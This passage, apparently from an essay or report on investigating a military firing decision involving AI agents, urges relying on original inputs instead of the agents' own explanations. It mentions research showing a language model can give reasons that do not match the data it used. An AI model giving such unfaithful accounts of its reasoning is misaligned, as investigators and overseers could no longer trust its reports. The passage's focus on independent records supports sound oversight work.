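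Investigators should rely on the original inputs and messages rather than the agents' own explanations. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model can reach a correct diagnosis and give reasons that do not match the data it used. The same could happen with a wrong decision to fire. Somebody other than the navy and the supplier should also hold a copy of these records, because both have reasons to prefer an account that blames only the officer.
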